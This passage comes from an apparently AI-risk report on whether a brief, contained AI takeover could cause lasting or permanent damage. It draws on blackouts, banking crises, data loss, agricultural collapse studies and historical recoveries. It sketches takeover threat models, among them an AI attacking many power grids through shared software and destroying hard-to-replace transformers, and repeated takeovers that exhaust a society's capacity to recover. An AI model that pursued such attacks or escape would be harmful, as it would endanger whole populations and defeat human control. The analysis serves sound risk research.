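The loss persists partly because companies invest less. Hakamada and her co-authors found that after a banking crisis, investment settled about 20% below its previous path, and spending on research and development about 10% below. Companies that don't buy new machines also miss the improvements built into them, so their productivity suffers even after they can borrow again.

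A contained takeover would cause lasting economic damage on this scale only if it set off a wider financial crisis. The Bank of England's rescue of the gilt market in 2022, which took 13 working days, may have prevented such a crisis. A takeover that lasted an afternoon could set a country's growth back by years if it started a crisis that the central bank failed to stop.

### Lost companies, equipment, data and skills

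Brazos Electric, a large Texas power co-operative, filed for bankruptcy within two weeks of the 2021 storm, after receiving a bill of about $2 billion for electricity it had bought at emergency prices. It kept supplying power throughout. Bankruptcy often changes who bears a loss but leaves the power stations and staff in place. The debts can last much longer than the emergency. Texas allowed some companies to cover the storm's costs with bonds that their customers will spend up to 30 years repaying.

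When a company closes, its capacity is lost if nobody takes over its work. Code Spaces, a small business that stored programmers' code, closed permanently in June 2014 after an attack that lasted about 12 hours. An intruder got into its Amazon Web Services account and, when the company tried to regain control, deleted most of its data and backups. This is probably the closest precedent for a brief seizure that permanently destroys an organisation. Keeping backups where an intruder can't reach them, which Code Spaces had not done, can prevent such an outcome.

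Governments can lose data permanently too. In September 2025 a fire at a South Korean data centre destroyed a storage system containing about 858 terabytes of civil servants' work files. The system had no external backup because officials had considered it too large to copy. The government kept operating, but some staff lost years of work.

Losing power at the wrong moment can be enough to ruin equipment. In December 2016, a fault cut electricity to the Portland aluminium smelter in Australia for about five and a half hours. Molten metal solidified in its production lines, output fell to less than a third of normal, and the owners needed months and more than A$200 million of public money to restart the lines. Without the subsidy, the plant might have closed. An AI system that controlled only the power line serving the smelter could do the same damage.

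Skills fade more slowly and are harder to measure. Louis Jacobson, Robert LaLonde and Daniel Sullivan followed experienced workers in Pennsylvania who lost their jobs at struggling companies in the early 1980s. About six years later, they were still earning roughly 25% less than they would have otherwise. Much of what they knew was useful mainly to their old employers. The economist James Tobin warned in 1980 that a decade of high unemployment would harm young workers similarly by depriving them of experience. An outage of a few days would not cause this kind of harm unless it closed workers' employers.

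### Food after a global loss of industry

None of these losses is close to a collapse of civilisation. An infrastructure failure would most plausibly cause one by disrupting food production, because modern farming depends on fuel, fertiliser, pesticides and irrigation.

*The Fragile State of Industrial Agriculture* (Moersdorf et al., 2024) examines an extreme case in which the whole world loses electricity and industry. It uses data on how yields of maize, rice, soybeans and wheat vary with industrial inputs such as fertilizer to predict what the same land would produce without them. In the first year, while farmers ration their stocks, yields would fall by 15% to 37%, depending on the crop. Once the stocks run out, the loss would grow to between 35% and 48%. Parts of Europe and the Americas could lose up to 75%, while most African countries would lose much less because their farmers use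 fewer of these inputs.

A later study by Florian Jehn and colleagues modelled trade after a similar loss of infrastructure and found that most countries would lose between a quarter and a half of their imports of the same four crops. Countries that grow little of their own food would face food shortages even if their neighbours' harvests were adequate.

These estimates cover harvests and trade, not deaths. People now feed roughly a third of the world's crop calories to animals, so they could offset some of the loss by eating the grain themselves. But stored food would not reach cities if lorries had no fuel. How many people starved would depend largely on whether governments could still move and ration the remaining food.

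The harder question is how a contained episode could cause the conditions the studies assume, in which electricity and industry fail almost everywhere and stay off for a year or more. The largest blackout on record, in India in July 2012, affected more than 600 million people, less than a tenth of the world's population, and most had power again within a day. Puerto Rico's blackout after Hurricane Maria affected a little over three million people and took about 11 months to repair completely. No blackout has been both as widespread as India's and as long as Puerto Rico's.

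Barrett and colleagues classify global catastrophes by which critical systems fail, how the harm spreads around the world, and why prevention and mitigation fail. Global spread is especially difficult for a blackout. Power lines connect some neighbouring continents, as between Spain and Morocco, but none cross the Atlantic, so a blackout in Europe cannot cascade to America through the grid. An AI system could attack many grids at once through software they share, but engineers could restart most of them within days unless it also destroyed large transformers or other equipment that takes years to replace. It would have to destroy such equipment on several continents before people stopped it. If it did, the episode would be contained only in the sense that the AI system eventually lost control.

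### Recovery from past collapses

Societies can survive enormous losses. The Black Death killed between a third and a half of Europe's people in the middle of the fourteenth century. The population took more than 150 years to recover, but farming, trade and government continued. Japanese cities recovered much faster from bombing in the Second World War. Donald Davis and David Weinstein found that most had regained their prewar size relative to other cities within about 15 years, though Hiroshima took about 30.

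Some recoveries have been very slow. Greek-speaking societies stopped writing after their palace states collapsed around 1200 BC, and started again, with a new alphabet, some 400 years later. In Britain, potters stopped using the wheel after Roman rule ended and did not return to it for nearly 300 years. The historian Bryan Ward-Perkins uses evidence like this to argue that economic complexity had made people vulnerable, because they had come to rely on specialists instead of local skills. When trade failed, many communities could not make even basic goods.

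That argument is worrying for modern societies, which are far more specialised. Most people in earlier societies grew food and could keep doing so after a government fell, but more than half of the world's people now live in towns and cities. A society rebuilding from very little would also have less coal and oil within easy reach, because earlier generations used up much of it.

Modern societies have advantages too. Millions of copies of books on farming, medicine and engineering exist around the world, whereas in Bronze Age Greece only a small group of palace clerks could write. Survivors would also have large amounts of refined metal and many working machines. Most past collapses were regional, so people elsewhere kept the lost skills and could bring them back. A contained episode would probably be regional too, so these cases are more relevant to it than to a worldwide disaster.

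Past survival is weaker evidence than it looks, because nobody would be alive to study a catastrophe that had killed everyone. Sienicki and Sienicki conclude that historical disasters show neither that societies will always recover nor that a future loss would be permanent.

### Harms that combine

The evidence so far concerns one disaster at a time. *A polycrisis threat model for AI* (Bales, 2025) considers the argument that AI will cause multiple harms, such as cyberattacks, disinformation and unemployment, and that these will interact, making the total much greater than the sum of what each would have caused alone. On this argument, the total could be large enough to destroy humanity's long-term potential.

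A short disruption can leave lasting damage mainly because one harm reduces a society's ability to deal with others. Responding to attacks uses up money and staff, as COVID-19 did when it left British hospitals with little spare capacity. Repeated disasters can cause *disaster fatigue*, in which people become defeatist and institutions work less well. Inequality can provoke unrest and weaken governments, and rich people who can pay for private hospitals have less reason to fix public ones. Disinformation makes it harder for people to agree on what has gone wrong.

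A contained episode could fit this pattern. A power cut would be harder to manage if half the population believed false reports about its cause, and a hospital that had used up its reserves responding to one cyberattack would be less ready for the next. Bales also argues that an AI takeover would be easier in a society already in crisis, because the AI system could succeed with less ability and people would be slower to organise against it.

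Interactions can also reduce harm. Bales accepts that a dramatic accident might lead to careful regulation that prevents other accidents, but leaves such cases aside because the paper is about how things could go badly. Bales aims to show only that a catastrophic polycrisis is plausible enough to study. The case for harmful interactions is reasonable, but it rests mainly on possible mechanisms and historical comparisons, and Bales does not measure how much worse the combined harm would be.

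Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, distinguishes *decisive* catastrophes, caused by one overwhelming event such as a takeover by a superintelligent system, from *accumulative* ones. In an accumulative catastrophe, many smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until a modest shock causes a collapse from which it cannot recover. Society may partly recover after each disruption and still become more fragile.

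Kasirzadeh illustrates this with an imagined world in 2040. In it, automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, fake material has made public debate almost impossible, and networks of hijacked household devices attack power grids. The scenario explains the idea clearly but is not evidence that these problems would combine as described. Kasirzadeh cites the coupled-network model of Buldyrev and colleagues to support the claim that local failures can spread and grow, but the model does not apply directly to real power grids.

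If Kasirzadeh is right, however, an episode that did little direct damage and ended in a day could still matter by using up the last reserves of a society already close to a threshold. Nobody has identified where such a threshold lies or shown that modern societies are near one.

### Reversible, lasting and permanent damage

Even a very severe combination of harms might not be permanent. Sienicki and Sienicki insist that anyone who claims the damage is permanent must explain why people could never recover. People can recover without recreating today's institutions or technology. The paper distinguishes three permanent outcomes: human extinction, a collapse after which people can never rebuild an adequate civilisation, and a lasting loss of human influence over the future.

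A long delay does not meet this standard either. If a country had not recovered 50 years after a disaster, that would show only that recovery takes more than 50 years. An observer in Greece in 1000 BC might have thought the loss of writing there was permanent.

Sienicki and Sienicki separate the chance of a catastrophe from the chance that it becomes permanent. If p is the probability of a catastrophe and Q is the probability of then avoiding every permanent outcome, the risk of a catastrophe leading to a permanent outcome is p(1 − Q). For example, a 1% chance of a catastrophe and a 95% chance of then avoiding a permanent outcome give a risk of 0.05%. They give no estimates of their own, and add a separate term for gradual losses of human influence that involve no catastrophe.

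The damage from a contained episode can be sorted in a similar way:

| Outcome | What remains afterwards | Closest precedents |
|---|---|---|
| Costly and reversible | Repair bills and lost time | The Microsoft 365 outage of 2026 |
| Lasting but limited | Deaths, closed companies, lower output or lost records, in a society that still works | Texas in 2021; banking crises |
| Permanent for humanity | Extinction, or no realistic way to regain an adequate civilisation or human control | None |

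One episode can produce both of the first two outcomes. For example, a blackout might end within a day but kill several hundred people. Those deaths are permanent, but humanity can still recover. Apollo Research's dollar-based severity classes do not capture this distinction well.

The second outcome would need a further cause to become the third. Extinction would require something that killed people everywhere, including those who depend little on electricity or trade. An irreversible collapse would require every region that could help others rebuild to lose its skills, tools and organisation. Permanent loss of human control would require an AI system, or a small group using one, to take power and keep it. A cascade through infrastructure might make any of these easier, but none of the evidence from blackouts, crashes or blocked trade suggests it would be enough alone.

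### Repeated episodes

Several contained episodes could do more harm than one if they came faster than people could recover. Suppose each episode removes ten points from a society's capacity of 100, and people repair half of any accumulated damage each year. With one episode a year, the loss just after each episode levels off just below 20 points. With one a month, people repair only about 6% of the damage between episodes, and the 15th brings capacity to zero. Real recovery is less regular and would probably slow as damage accumulated.

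If each banking crisis permanently cut output by 10%, an economy growing by 2% a year would need a little over five years to return to its earlier level. If crises came more often than that, the economy would shrink over time. Cerra and Saxena think a less extreme version of this helps explain why many poor countries have fallen further behind rich ones, since poor countries have deeper and more frequent crises and lose some output permanently in each.

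Ukraine is probably the best real test of repeated damage to infrastructure. Starting in October 2022, Russia repeatedly attacked Ukraine's power system with missiles and drones. In the spring of 2024 alone, Ukraine lost about nine gigawatts of generating capacity, and many people later had electricity for only part of the day. But engineers kept the grid working, and the state continued to function. They had outside help, including imported electricity and donated transformers, which might not be available if AI systems were attacking the donor countries too.

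People also learn from disruptions. British regulators required larger buffers after the gilt crisis, and CrowdStrike began releasing its updates in stages. If people fix the weakness behind each disruption, the next one has to come from a different weakness. But AI systems might find new weaknesses faster than people can repair them, and disaster fatigue could slow the repairs.

Repeated takeovers make a regional collapse more plausible than a single one does, particularly if the attacks come close together and hit the places that would otherwise send help. But people could start rebuilding once the attacks stopped, so repetition alone does not explain why a collapse would be permanent. The most direct route to a permanent outcome would be a series of contained takeovers that left people too weak to end a later one.
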